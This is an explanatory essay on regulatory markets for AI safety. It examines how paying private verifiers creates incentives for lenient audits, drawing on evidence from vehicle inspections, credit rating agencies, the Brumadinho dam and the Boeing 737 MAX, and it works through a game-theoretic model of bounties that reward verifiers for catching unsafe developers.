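# Vigilant incentives in regulatory markets: paying private AI verifiers to catch safety failures

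## Regulatory markets and the role of private verifiers

In a regulatory market, a government sets the results that companies in an industry must achieve and licenses competing private firms to hold the companies to those results. Each company must hire one of the licensed firms. In the version for artificial intelligence, the companies are developers of advanced AI systems, and the private firms are verifiers that examine a developer's systems and practices for dangers, such as a model that would help someone build a weapon. Verifiers are also called private regulators, auditors or independent verification organizations (IVOs).

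Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed the scheme for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which they first circulated in December 2019. Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had already argued for private regulators in the wider economy. Hadfield and Clark (2026) gave a fuller account in *Regulatory Markets*. By then Clark was at Anthropic, one of the developers that such a market would regulate.

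In a regulatory market, the government sets the required outcomes and private verifiers work out how to achieve them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring software that disadvantages one group without good reason. In conventional regulation, an agency writes the technical rules and inspects companies for compliance. Under self-regulation, companies choose their own goals and can decline to take part.

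### From target to licence review

Suppose a company, Norwood, is training a language model that can answer expert questions in biology. Hadfield and Clark sketch a market to regulate the danger such a model poses, and Norwood would go through it roughly as follows.

The government sets the target that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to produce biological weapons. It announces when it will begin to license verifiers and by when every developer must have a contract with one. Nobody can yet express the target as a number, so a group of experts judges license applicants against a general principle. In Hadfield and Clark's wording, a verifier's work must warrant "high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts to misuse it. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they watch the verifiers work.

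Norwood now compares the licensed verifiers on price and on how much trouble their methods will cause it, and signs with one called Tarn. The contract, backed by the government's authorization, lets Tarn impose requirements and collect fines. Tarn's staff then attack the model, which is called red teaming. Biologists try to get dangerous instructions out of it, and software searches for meaningless-looking strings of characters that get past the model's safeguards when added to a question. Suppose Tarn finds two ways past the safeguards. Norwood retrains the model, and Tarn attacks it again and finds nothing more. Norwood then gets its certificate and releases the model.

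The licence review covers only Tarn. To check whether Tarn's methods achieve the outcome, the government may audit a random sample of Tarn's cases or mount its own attacks. If the results are poor, it can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it, and Norwood may have to find another verifier. Norwood can also switch verifiers for its own reasons. This arrangement spares the government a lot of work. Hadfield and Clark imagine the government overseeing five or ten verifiers in a field with a thousand companies. But the government then learns about Norwood's model largely from a firm that Norwood picked and pays.

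### Why give the work to private firms

Agencies know less about AI systems than developers do, and they have less money to catch up. Clark and Hadfield note that in 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion across all of science, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. They doubt that public bodies can recruit enough engineers to close this gap. A market could attract these engineers, because a developer's safety team could leave and set up as a verifier. Clark and Hadfield name OpenAI's safety and policy team as a candidate. They also expect developers to share data more readily with a private firm under contract than with a government that might misuse it.

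Legislatures also cannot keep detailed technical requirements up to date for systems that change every few months, and most have left the detail to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark criticize the result. Their main example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a business to adopt a policy on responsible AI, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but it leaves the technical content of all this to the business. China's standards authorities were much more specific. Under their 2024 requirements for generative AI, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. An inspector can check this quickly, but Hadfield and Clark note that it is unknown whether the requirements make the systems any better.

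They also object to standards bodies on democratic grounds. What counts as unfair treatment by an algorithm is a political question, and engineers employed by the industry have no mandate to settle it. In a regulatory market, the government therefore sets the required outcomes and lets private verifiers choose only the methods.

The remaining argument is that competition will improve the methods. A verifier with a cheaper or less disruptive test wins clients, so it has a reason to invest in better tests. However, under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, verifiers are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public, because the licence already guarantees that protection. Public safety therefore depends heavily on the licence. The government can count driverless car accidents and see which verifier's clients have too many, but with Norwood's model there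 may be nothing to count, since the harm is rare and may not have happened yet. A lax verifier would then look much like an efficient one from outside, and it would be cheaper. Clark and Hadfield accept that without strong oversight verifiers may compete by lowering their standards.

Clark and Hadfield examine two precedents, which give the idea moderate support. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, five countries accept one private audit of a manufacturer in place of five separate ones, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This is good evidence that companies will use such a market, though Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge how well the audits worked. The second precedent, the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, is less encouraging. A public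 board has overseen several competing regulators there since a 2007 reform, but a lawyer who wants a different regulator generally has to qualify for a different professional title. Hardly anyone can switch, and the regulators have mostly carried on as before. AI poses a further difficulty, because a field with only two or three developers may not have enough business to support several verifiers.

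### Voluntary versions

Hadfield and Clark would compel developers to take part, whereas Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let them choose and would reward those who join with protection from tort lawsuits. Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone's carelessness injures them or damages their property. Ball's "safe harbour" would prevent anyone from suing a certified developer in tort over harm that a user caused by misusing its model. The developer would stay liable for harm from its own use of the model, for instance if a system escaped from an internal test and began defrauding strangers. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

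Verifiers in this scheme publish their own technical standards and audit each client once a year. A government commission periodically audits and relicenses the verifiers. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, all of that verifier's clients lose their safe harbour, so developers have a reason to avoid verifiers known to be lenient. Ball also proposes that verifiers examine the whole company rather than individual models, arguing that models now change almost weekly and are a poor unit to regulate.

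Norwood needs a certificate to do business in the compulsory market, but not under Ball's voluntary design. There, a certificate is worth roughly as much to Norwood as the lawsuits it expects to avoid by having one. If it expects to avoid few, or finds every verifier too demanding, it can stay out. Ball regards this as a healthy test of the scheme against ordinary liability law. But a strict verifier can then lose a client that opts out of certification, as well as one that switches to a more lenient verifier.

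Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* (2025) proposes a similar plan. Fathom is a nonprofit policy organization where Ball held a fellowship. Under its plan, a state or federal government sets safety goals, IVOs write the technical criteria, and developers who meet them earn a seal of approval. A state could make the seal more attractive by adding legal protection, though the protection Fathom has in mind is weaker than Ball's. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a report of a conference session, describes it as a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer met a heightened standard of care. A court would start by assuming that the developer was careful, and the injured person could try to prove otherwise. Ball discusses a broad presumption of this kind as a possible substitute for the safe harbour, and expects that some developers would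 then not bother to join.

Fathom has since moved part of the way back towards compulsion. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from June 2026, calls for mandatory verification for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, and keeps the voluntary scheme for ordinary harm to people and property. It also says that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the mandatory one, which is a considerable concession because competition was supposed to be the means of improving verification. Legislatures have begun to take up these ideas, including Connecticut's, with a pilot scheme. In most versions, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out.

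### Issuing a pass and finding what is wrong

Developers pay verifiers for certification, but the public needs verifiers to detect safety failures, and a verifier can certify developers without detecting any. For example, if one developer in ten is unsafe, a verifier that certifies all ten without checking them is right about nine and misses the unsafe one.

The field's vocabulary partly reflects this difference. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training, and "evaluation" to mean measuring the properties of a system or an organization. They use "audit" for work that includes both and relies on non-public information. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes a similar distinction between laws that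 call for measuring what a model does and laws that call for checking claims about it, and groups certification with the latter. The distinction matters because a developer can prove every claim it makes about a model and still release something dangerous if none of the claims covered the danger.

Audits also differ in what they examine. A procedural audit looks at policies, responsibilities and records. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic and OpenAI both hold, is based on this kind of audit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the auditor as checking whether management processes exist. A technical test, such as Tarn's attack on Norwood's model, examines the system itself. Fathom insists on technical testing and compares it to a crash test.

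Neither governance audits nor model tests are enough on their own. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that governance audits can lose touch with technical reality and cannot by themselves assure that a system is safe. But testing the released model will not reveal that thieves could copy it, or that the company is running a more dangerous one in-house. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a diligent verifier has to trust the company about some things.

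Detection also takes work, and in simple cases one can calculate how much. If a fraction *f* of a developer's projects has some fault, and a verifier inspects *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* works this out for auditors who question researchers to check whether they understand the work AI has done for them. If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 inspections give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If one in twenty would fail, 14 inspections give about an even chance, and 90 give a 99% chance. This calculation assumes that faults are independent and that the verifier has no clues about where to look. A verifier that finds nothing in 14 inspections can still issue the same certificate as one that does 90.

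### The detection rate and the profit gap

Two quantities describe the problem. The detection rate is the probability that a verifier finds unsafe conduct when it is present. If one project in twenty is faulty, the rate is about a half for the verifier that inspects 14 projects and 99% for the one that inspects 90. The profit gap is how much more a verifier earns by checking poorly than by checking well, before the government adds any incentive. Ninety inspections cost more than fourteen, and a developer that only wants the certificate has little reason to pay the difference.

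*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market mathematically using these quantities. In its basic version, a low-quality verifier detects nothing and breaks even, while a high-quality verifier has a real chance of detecting unsafe conduct but loses 1 unit, the same amount that safety measures cost a developer. Bova and colleagues assumed this profit gap of 1 and did not measure it in an actual market, but high-quality verifiers would plausibly earn less, since skilled staff and good tools are expensive. Without added incentives, verifiers in the model choose to be low-quality, even where good checking would be worth more to society than it costs.

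A flat subsidy does not remove the financial advantage of being a poor verifier. If the government pays every verifier the same sum *g*, a poor one earns *g* and a good one earns *g* − 1, so the poor one still earns 1 more. The government would like to pay only good verifiers, but it cannot identify them from the certificates they issue. Designers of a regulatory market must therefore find a way to make detecting safety failures profitable despite this limitation.

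## How payment by the assessed firm weakens the check

A verifier saves money by checking poorly whether or not its client cares about the result, and most clients do care. Norwood wants to release its biology model, and Tarn, the verifier it hired, wants to keep Norwood as a client. This can lead to a lenient verdict in several ways, few of which involve a bribe and some of which do not require anyone to intend leniency. A measure that prevents one may not prevent another, so it is useful to consider them separately.

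### Shopping for a lenient verifier

If Tarn is strict, Norwood can hire another verifier. Developers will learn from experience and from one another which verifiers pass the most models. They can sign with a lenient one at the start or switch to one after a bad draft report. Strict verifiers lose business to lenient ones, and certificates become less reliable on average even if no verifier lowers its standards.

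A firm can benefit from shopping among verifiers even when they are all honest. Suppose three verifiers each have a 20% chance of missing the same fault, and their mistakes are independent. Norwood gets a pass 20% of the time if it must accept the first verdict, but 49% of the time if it can try all three and use the best result.

Prosecutors have alleged that the mining company Vale replaced reluctant safety auditors more than once. In January 2019 one of Vale's dams, which held mining waste, burst at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. According to the prosecutors, who drew on unnamed witnesses, the inspection firm Tractebel had refused to certify the dam (Insurance Journal, 2019). Vale then said it would no longer use Tractebel for regular inspections there, citing a disagreement over how to judge safety. It relied instead on the German firm TÜV SÜD, which certified the dam.

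In May 2018, a TÜV SÜD employee wrote of the Brumadinho dam that "everything points that it won't pass", in an email that Fox News (2019) published in translation. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, employees found that the dam was less stable than required, then used new, faulty calculations to declare it safe four months before it burst. The centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho* adds that TÜV SÜD lowered the required safety factor until the measured value met it. Vale's own inquiry found that the scientific article TÜV SÜD cited for this was not meant to set minimum factors. The inquiry also identified a conflict of interest in how Vale hired the firm. TÜV SÜD accepted a considerably larger consultancy contract from Vale at about the time of the audit.

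TÜV SÜD denies the allegations and says its declaration described the dam's condition at the time the firm sent it to Vale. In May 2026, prosecutors in Munich expected to finish their investigation by early 2027. The SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, charged Vale with manipulating safety audits from 2016 onwards. Vale settled without admitting or denying the charges, as reported in Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023). We can't tell from one disaster how often clients replace strict auditors. But if the prosecutors are right, Vale easily found a more lenient auditor, and the result was exposed only when the dam collapsed.

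### Illustration: what a failing report costs Tarn

Norwood may never need to switch verifiers, because Tarn can work out in advance what a failing report would cost it. Suppose Tarn has found a dangerous fault, and Norwood does not want to delay its release to fix it. If Tarn passes the model, Norwood will certainly renew the contract. A failing report cuts the chance of renewal by half. Future fees from Norwood, after costs, are worth $10 million to Tarn. An honest report therefore costs Tarn, on average:

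0.5 × $10 million = $5 million

A false pass carries a risk too. Suppose the discovery rate, the probability that the government later learns of a failure the verifier missed, is 5%. If Tarn loses an amount *P* when this happens, its expected loss from the false pass is 0.05 × *P*. Honesty is more profitable only if this loss exceeds $5 million, so *P* must exceed $100 million, ten times the value of the client.

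In general, the penalty must exceed *qV*/*d*, where *q* is the fall in the chance of renewal, *V* is the value of future business and *d* is the discovery rate. A penalty just above $10 million is enough if the government learns of half of all false passes, but it must exceed $500 million if the government learns of only one in a hundred. Tarn may own far less than that, and a fine larger than a firm's assets deters it no more than a fine that takes everything it has.

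The figures are invented, and the calculation treats Tarn as caring only about money. Real evaluators have professional pride and would not want to be responsible for deaths, which lowers the penalty needed. Besides fines, *P* includes damages and the loss of any other clients who would leave Tarn once people learned of the false pass.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

Car emissions tests provide good evidence that inspectors respond to the fear of losing customers. New York State licenses private garages to run the tests, and car owners choose which garage to use. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A station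 that loses a customer can lose much more than the test fee, because most stations also do repairs, and servicing and repairing a single car can bring in over $2,200 a year, roughly half of it gross profit.

Bennett and colleagues then counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so each rival led stations to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth rival, though the estimates are imprecise for that many rivals.

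Stations with many others nearby might pass more vehicles for reasons besides competition, such as learning repair tricks from one another. To test for this, Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that inspect only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

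The most telling comparison is between cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and later ones. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, and a car with too many incomplete self-checks cannot pass. The older cars are allowed two incomplete self-checks and the newer ones only one, so cheating is easier with the older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better repairs or customer service would not explain why the effect stops at a particular model year.

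New stations also responded much more to competition than established ones did. About three-quarters of new stations closed within two years, so they badly needed customers. New AI verifiers could be in a similar position, and regulatory markets rely on them for new methods.

This evidence is strong for observational data, but each additional rival has only a small effect. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass, which means that much of the leniency must have other causes. The fixed price may also matter, because garages that cannot undercut each other have to attract customers in other ways, such as leniency. AI verifiers could compete on price as well as leniency, but charging less would give them a reason to check less.

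### Careful checking that buyers cannot see

A developer can get a poor check even if it puts no pressure on its verifier, because thorough and cursory verifiers issue the same certificate. A developer that wants a thorough check will struggle to tell which verifiers provide one, and struggle even more to prove to customers that it paid for one. The public would benefit most from thorough checking but does not pay for it. Competition on price then drives thorough verifiers out of the market or makes them less thorough.

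This raises the penalty needed in the example. Suppose that Tarn has not yet examined Norwood's model, that one such model in ten has a dangerous fault, and that a thorough check costs an extra $1 million and always finds the fault. Checking thoroughly and reporting honestly costs Tarn $1 million plus a 10% chance of losing $5 million, or $1.5 million on average. If Tarn skips the check and passes the model, it pays the penalty only if the model is faulty and the government finds out, a 0.5% chance (10% × 5%). To make skipping the check more expensive on average, the penalty must exceed $300 million, three times the amount needed to stop Tarn from hiding a fault it has already found. Tarn's staff may also find it easier to skip a check than to lie about what they found.

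Reputation is the usual answer to this problem. A verifier whose certificates prove unreliable should lose the trust that makes them worth buying, and a firm that expects large profits from being trusted has a lot to protect. Credit rating agencies have relied on this argument for decades. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top down to "junk". Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead, at about the time when cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying, as noted by Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

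The agencies' failures since then are well known. Clark and Hadfield point out that Orange County, California, got the highest possible rating for a bond a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and that the energy company Enron had high ratings right up to its bankruptcy in 2001. In 2008 the agencies downgraded entire classes of mortgage-backed securities from AAA to junk almost overnight. These examples suggest that agencies were lenient with paying clients, but they do not prove it. Anyone who looks back at bankruptcies will find some bad ratings, and an honest agency can misjudge a housing market.

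Becker and Milbourn looked for more systematic evidence in the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of 1995–2006, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 30% to 36% in finance. Because Fitch's growth varied by industry, Becker and Milbourn could compare how ratings from the two dominant agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, changed where Fitch grew quickly and where it did not.

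Where Fitch had a larger share, the other two agencies gave higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point increase in its share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. With stricter controls for differences between firms, the figure was about one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. Ratings also became less useful for predicting default. Firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safer when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

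Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect theirs. They doubt that borrowers were shopping for ratings, since S&P and Moody's rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays. Their study provides little evidence about the 2008 financial crisis because it does not cover the mortgage securities at its centre.

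Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they used the same measure of competition but controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. The evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance ratings which found that a second agency's entry made the ratings more informative.

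The evidence that competition corrupts the checker is therefore much firmer for garages than for rating agencies. One plausible reason is that a car owner can take a failed car to the next garage, whereas a company cannot stop S&P from rating its bonds. An AI developer in a regulatory market would be more like the car owner. Reputation may not be much of a safeguard either. Clark and Hadfield cite research finding that, after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings and damaged its reputation, it won business back by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

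### Side contracts, future jobs and a shared outlook

A client can also reward leniency outside the audit contract. In New York, the reward was ordinary repair work. For TÜV SÜD, it may have been the consultancy contract. This can happen without an explicit bargain, as long as the verifier expects a strict audit to reduce its chance of getting the larger contract. A rule that audit fees must not depend on the result doesn't cover that other contract.

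The reward for a lenient report can also go to an employee of the verifier instead of the verifier itself. Suppose one of Tarn's biologists hopes to work at Norwood, which pays better. She has a reason to avoid arguing with people who may become her managers, even if Tarn would gain from a strict report. A fine on Tarn may not deter her, since she expects to leave before anyone discovers the fault. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and audited companies, in either direction.

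People who trained together or worked for the same companies may also agree about which dangers are serious, and so overlook the same ones even if nobody pays them to. Workplace habits matter too. Bennett and colleagues cite research that found that vehicle inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new station. Inspectors earn hourly wages and undercover operations have rarely caught them taking bribes, so their leniency seems to come mainly from the station's practices.

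The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, shows both the staffing problem and the problem of outlook. Before 2004, manufacturers paid the engineers who checked their designs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the engineers reported directly to the FAA. After that, the manufacturers' managers supervised them. Clark and Hadfield cite press reports that managers at Boeing discouraged employees from reporting safety problems with the plane's software. This arrangement was self-certification, which independent verifiers are meant to replace.

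But officials whom Boeing did not pay were lenient too. In 2012 government investigators confirmed complaints by FAA staff that their managers were overriding attempts to hold Boeing to account. In one case, FAA managers rejected a staff recommendation to remove an administrator of Boeing's certification unit. Changing who pays the checker, as researchers did with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, would not by itself have prevented the managers' leniency.

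### Whether a licence prevents leniency

Clark and Hadfield address most of these problems through licensing, which is supposed to stop verifiers from competing by lowering the quality of their checks. This works only if the government can observe that quality and is willing to take a licence away.

New York met both conditions to some extent. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of inspection stations, some of them undercover. These audits and customer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, about 1.5% of the stations in Bennett and colleagues' sample. Most industries face far less enforcement, yet competition still made stations more lenient during those years. Tests that are harder to fake seem to have curbed leniency more than the threat of losing a licence did, since competition had almost no effect on the newer cars, which undergo such tests. This is a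 difficulty for regulatory markets, because they leave the choice of test to the verifier. A government that prescribed a test that is hard to fake would give up some of the experimentation that the market is supposed to encourage.

The government met neither condition with rating agencies. The SEC began approving agencies in 1973 without setting up any direct oversight of them. In 2006, Congress gave the SEC more powers but prohibited it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. By then, so many financial rules referred to the approved agencies' ratings that removing a large agency would have been too disruptive to be a credible threat. The agencies also had little to fear from lawsuits. In the study of government bond ratings, stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business, which gives Clark and Hadfield some support.

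Oversight takes staff as well as legal powers. In fiscal year 2014, one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did certification work on the agency's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine of them. Clark and Hadfield treat this case as a warning for their own proposal. They also hope that verifiers will watch one another and expose rivals that cheat. This could help, but the incentive is weaker than it looks. A garage that loses customers to a lenient neighbour can either report the neighbour or become lenient too, and the New York results suggest that many did the latter. An AI verifier would find it even harder to report a rival, because confidentiality would prevent it from seeing the rival's tests.

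Clark and Hadfield want developers to be able to switch verifiers easily, because that makes verifiers compete. But in New York, leniency rose with competition where customers could easily leave, and not where they couldn't or seldom did. The easier it is to switch, the more the scheme depends on the government's ability to detect bad checking.

### How AI differs from cars and bonds

A garage with thousands of customers loses little income when one leaves, but a verifier of the most advanced AI models might have only three customers. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other industries often have to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their income, and that this may be hard to do in frontier AI. A 10% limit requires at least ten clients of equal size.

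The threat of losing a licence also deters a verifier more when it has more clients. In the illustration, suppose that losing the licence is the only penalty for a false pass, and that each of Tarn's clients is worth $10 million. With three clients, Tarn has a 5% chance of losing $30 million, an expected loss of $1.5 million. That is much less than the $5 million an honest report would cost. The threat is enough to deter a false pass only if Tarn has more than ten such clients.

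Unlike car owners, developers also control access to what is being tested. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators working under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, in which the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to keep the developer happy even if it charges nothing. It can be lenient by accepting a narrow question. Tarn could truthfully report that a model resists one kind of attack and leave out the kinds it was not asked to try. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes a related problem in New York City, where a 2021 law requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

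The worst failures are also rare, which makes the discovery rate hard to raise. An undercover inspector can bring a car with a known fault to a garage and see whether it passes. Bonds default often enough for researchers to check ratings against the results, though this can take years. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may never be used for that, and if it is, investigators may not be able to trace the attack back to the model. Some false passes would be discovered quickly, because outsiders can attack a released model and publish what they find. They cannot test models that a developer uses only internally, or the developer's protections against theft. In those areas the discovery rate could be well below the 5% in the illustration. If a disaster does expose the fault, the damage could be far greater than anything the verifier could pay for.

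Expertise is scarce too. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many people qualified for this work own shares in the developers, and former employees of a private company may not be able to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Where a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees of developers work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

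The shortage also makes it harder to revoke a licence. If a government has licensed three verifiers and removes one, the other two may not have the staff to take over its clients. The government would then have to halt those developers' releases, let them go ahead unchecked or leave the bad verifier in place. Becker and Milbourn's results suggest one possible advantage of having few verifiers, since each could earn enough to have a reputation worth protecting. But such a verifier would also be hard to replace, as the large rating agencies were.

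## Why bounties for caught failures stop working

Good and poor verifiers issue the same certificates, so a government that wants to pay only the good ones needs another sign of quality. The obvious sign is catching a safety failure, which good verifiers can do and poor ones usually can't. Under a bounty incentive, the government pays verifiers only when they catch a developer acting unsafely. Bova and colleagues called this a "bounty incentive" in the 2023 preprint of their model and an "adversarial incentive" in the 2024 journal version.

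A bounty can be much smaller than a penalty and have the same effect. In the earlier illustration, the government needed a penalty of more than $100 million to make Tarn report a fault it had already found. A bounty just above the $5 million in business that Tarn would lose by reporting honestly would also work, because Tarn would collect it whether or not false passes ever come to light. If a thorough check costs $1 million and one model in ten has a fault, the bounty would have to exceed $15 million to make the check worthwhile too, compared with a penalty of $300 million.

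Economists have long liked rewards of this kind. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler compared punishing law enforcers for weak enforcement with rewarding them for success, and preferred the reward, according to *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021).

However, the $15 million figure holds only if one model in ten stays faulty. If thorough checking makes developers more careful, and only one model in a hundred is faulty, the bounty has to exceed $105 million. If none is faulty, no bounty is large enough. Bova and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect this response from developers, and it also predicts what verifiers would do next.

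### The players and the race

In the model, 50 verifiers check 50 developers, and a government sets the verifiers' incentives. Each verifier first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality, and developers see this choice before deciding how to behave. The model assigns each developer a verifier, so developers cannot choose a lenient one.

The developers then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. This race comes from a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) developed in *To regulate or not*, which had no verifiers. A developer can always act safely, always act unsafely, or be conditional, which means that it acts safely only if its verifier is high-quality. (Han and colleagues also had a conditional player, but theirs copied its rival's last move.)

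| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Bova and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Prize for winning the race | *B*/*W* = 100 |
| *W* | Rounds the race takes at the safe speed | |
| *c* | Cost of safety measures per round | 1 |
| *s* | Speed of an unsafe developer, where the safe speed is 1 | 1.5 |
| *p*<sub>r</sub> | Probability that a disaster wipes out an unsafe developer's winnings | 0.6 |
| *p* | Probability of no disaster, 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub> | 0.4 |
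| *p*<sub>h</sub> | Detection rate of a high-quality verifier | 0.6 |
| *p*<sub>l</sub> | Detection rate of a low-quality verifier | 0 |
| *φ* | Speed of a caught developer, as a fraction of the safe speed | 0.5 |
| *r*<sub>h</sub>, *r*<sub>l</sub> | Profit of a high- and a low-quality verifier before any incentive | −1, 0 |
| *g* | Government payment to a verifier, here the bounty per catch | 1.2 |

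Developers also earn a little from ordinary sales in each round (*b*, set at 4), but Bova and colleagues leave these earnings out of the payoffs because they hardly affect the results.

All payoffs are averages per round. A developer that wins at the safe speed earns *B*/*W*. An unsafe winner finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, which raises the payoff to *sB*/*W*, but it keeps its winnings only if there is no disaster, so its expected payoff is *psB*/*W*. Two developers that behave alike have equal chances of winning. A safe developer always loses to an unsafe one that escapes detection.

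When a verifier catches an unsafe developer, it slows the developer down to the fraction *φ* of the safe speed. At half speed, a caught developer still beats a safe rival one time in three, or *φ*/(1 + *φ*), and no longer risks a disaster. If a verifier catches only one of two unsafe developers, the other wins. If it catches both, it bars both from the race. A developer's payoffs under a high-quality verifier are then:

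| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *B*/2*W* − *c* | [*p*<sub>h</sub>/(1 + *φ*)] × *B*/*W* − *c* |
| Unsafe | [*ps*(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub>) + *p*<sub>h</sub>*φ*/(1 + *φ*)] × *B*/*W* | *ps*(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub><sup>2</sup>) × *B*/2*W* |

Under a low-quality verifier, *p*<sub>l</sub> replaces *p*<sub>h</sub>. With the example's values, the payoffs are:

| Developer's conduct | Low-quality verifier | High-quality verifier |
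|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 60 | 44 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 30 | 19.2 |

### The dilemma zone

Under a low-quality verifier, a developer gets a higher payoff by acting unsafely, whatever its rival does. It gets 60 rather than 49 against a safe rival, and 30 rather than −1 against an unsafe one. Both developers therefore act unsafely and get 30 each, although they would get 49 each if both acted safely.

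Whether such a conflict arises depends on the product *ps*, which weighs the speed gained against the risk taken. In the example it is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The safety cost *c* is tiny beside the prize, so it can be ignored. Two safe developers then earn *B*/2*W* each, and two unsafe ones earn *psB*/2*W* each. Society in this model is simply the developers' combined payoff, so society prefers safety when:

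*ps* < 1

Developers' behavior depends on how they learn. From time to time, a developer compares its payoff with another's and copies that developer with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*β*Δ</sup>), where Δ is how much more the other one earns and *β*, the learning rate, is 0.02. For example, it copies a developer that earns 50 more about 73% of the time. Rarely, a developer tries a new strategy at random. When developers learn this way, the more likely of two strategies to take over is the one that earns more against a population split evenly between them, which game theorists call the risk-dominant strategy.

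Against such a population, and without detection, a safe developer meets a safe rival half the time and earns *B*/2*W*. It earns nothing the other half. An unsafe developer earns *psB*/*W* half the time and *psB*/2*W* the other half. Safety does better when 1/2 > *ps* + *ps*/2, which simplifies to:

*ps* < 1/3

The dilemma zone is the range between these thresholds, where *ps* is more than 1/3 and less than 1. Society wants developers to be safe there, but competition makes them unsafe. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks from 33% to 78%, and the example's 60% is well inside it. Below 33%, a verifier that slowed developers down would cause overregulation. Above 78%, developers are safe without anyone checking them.

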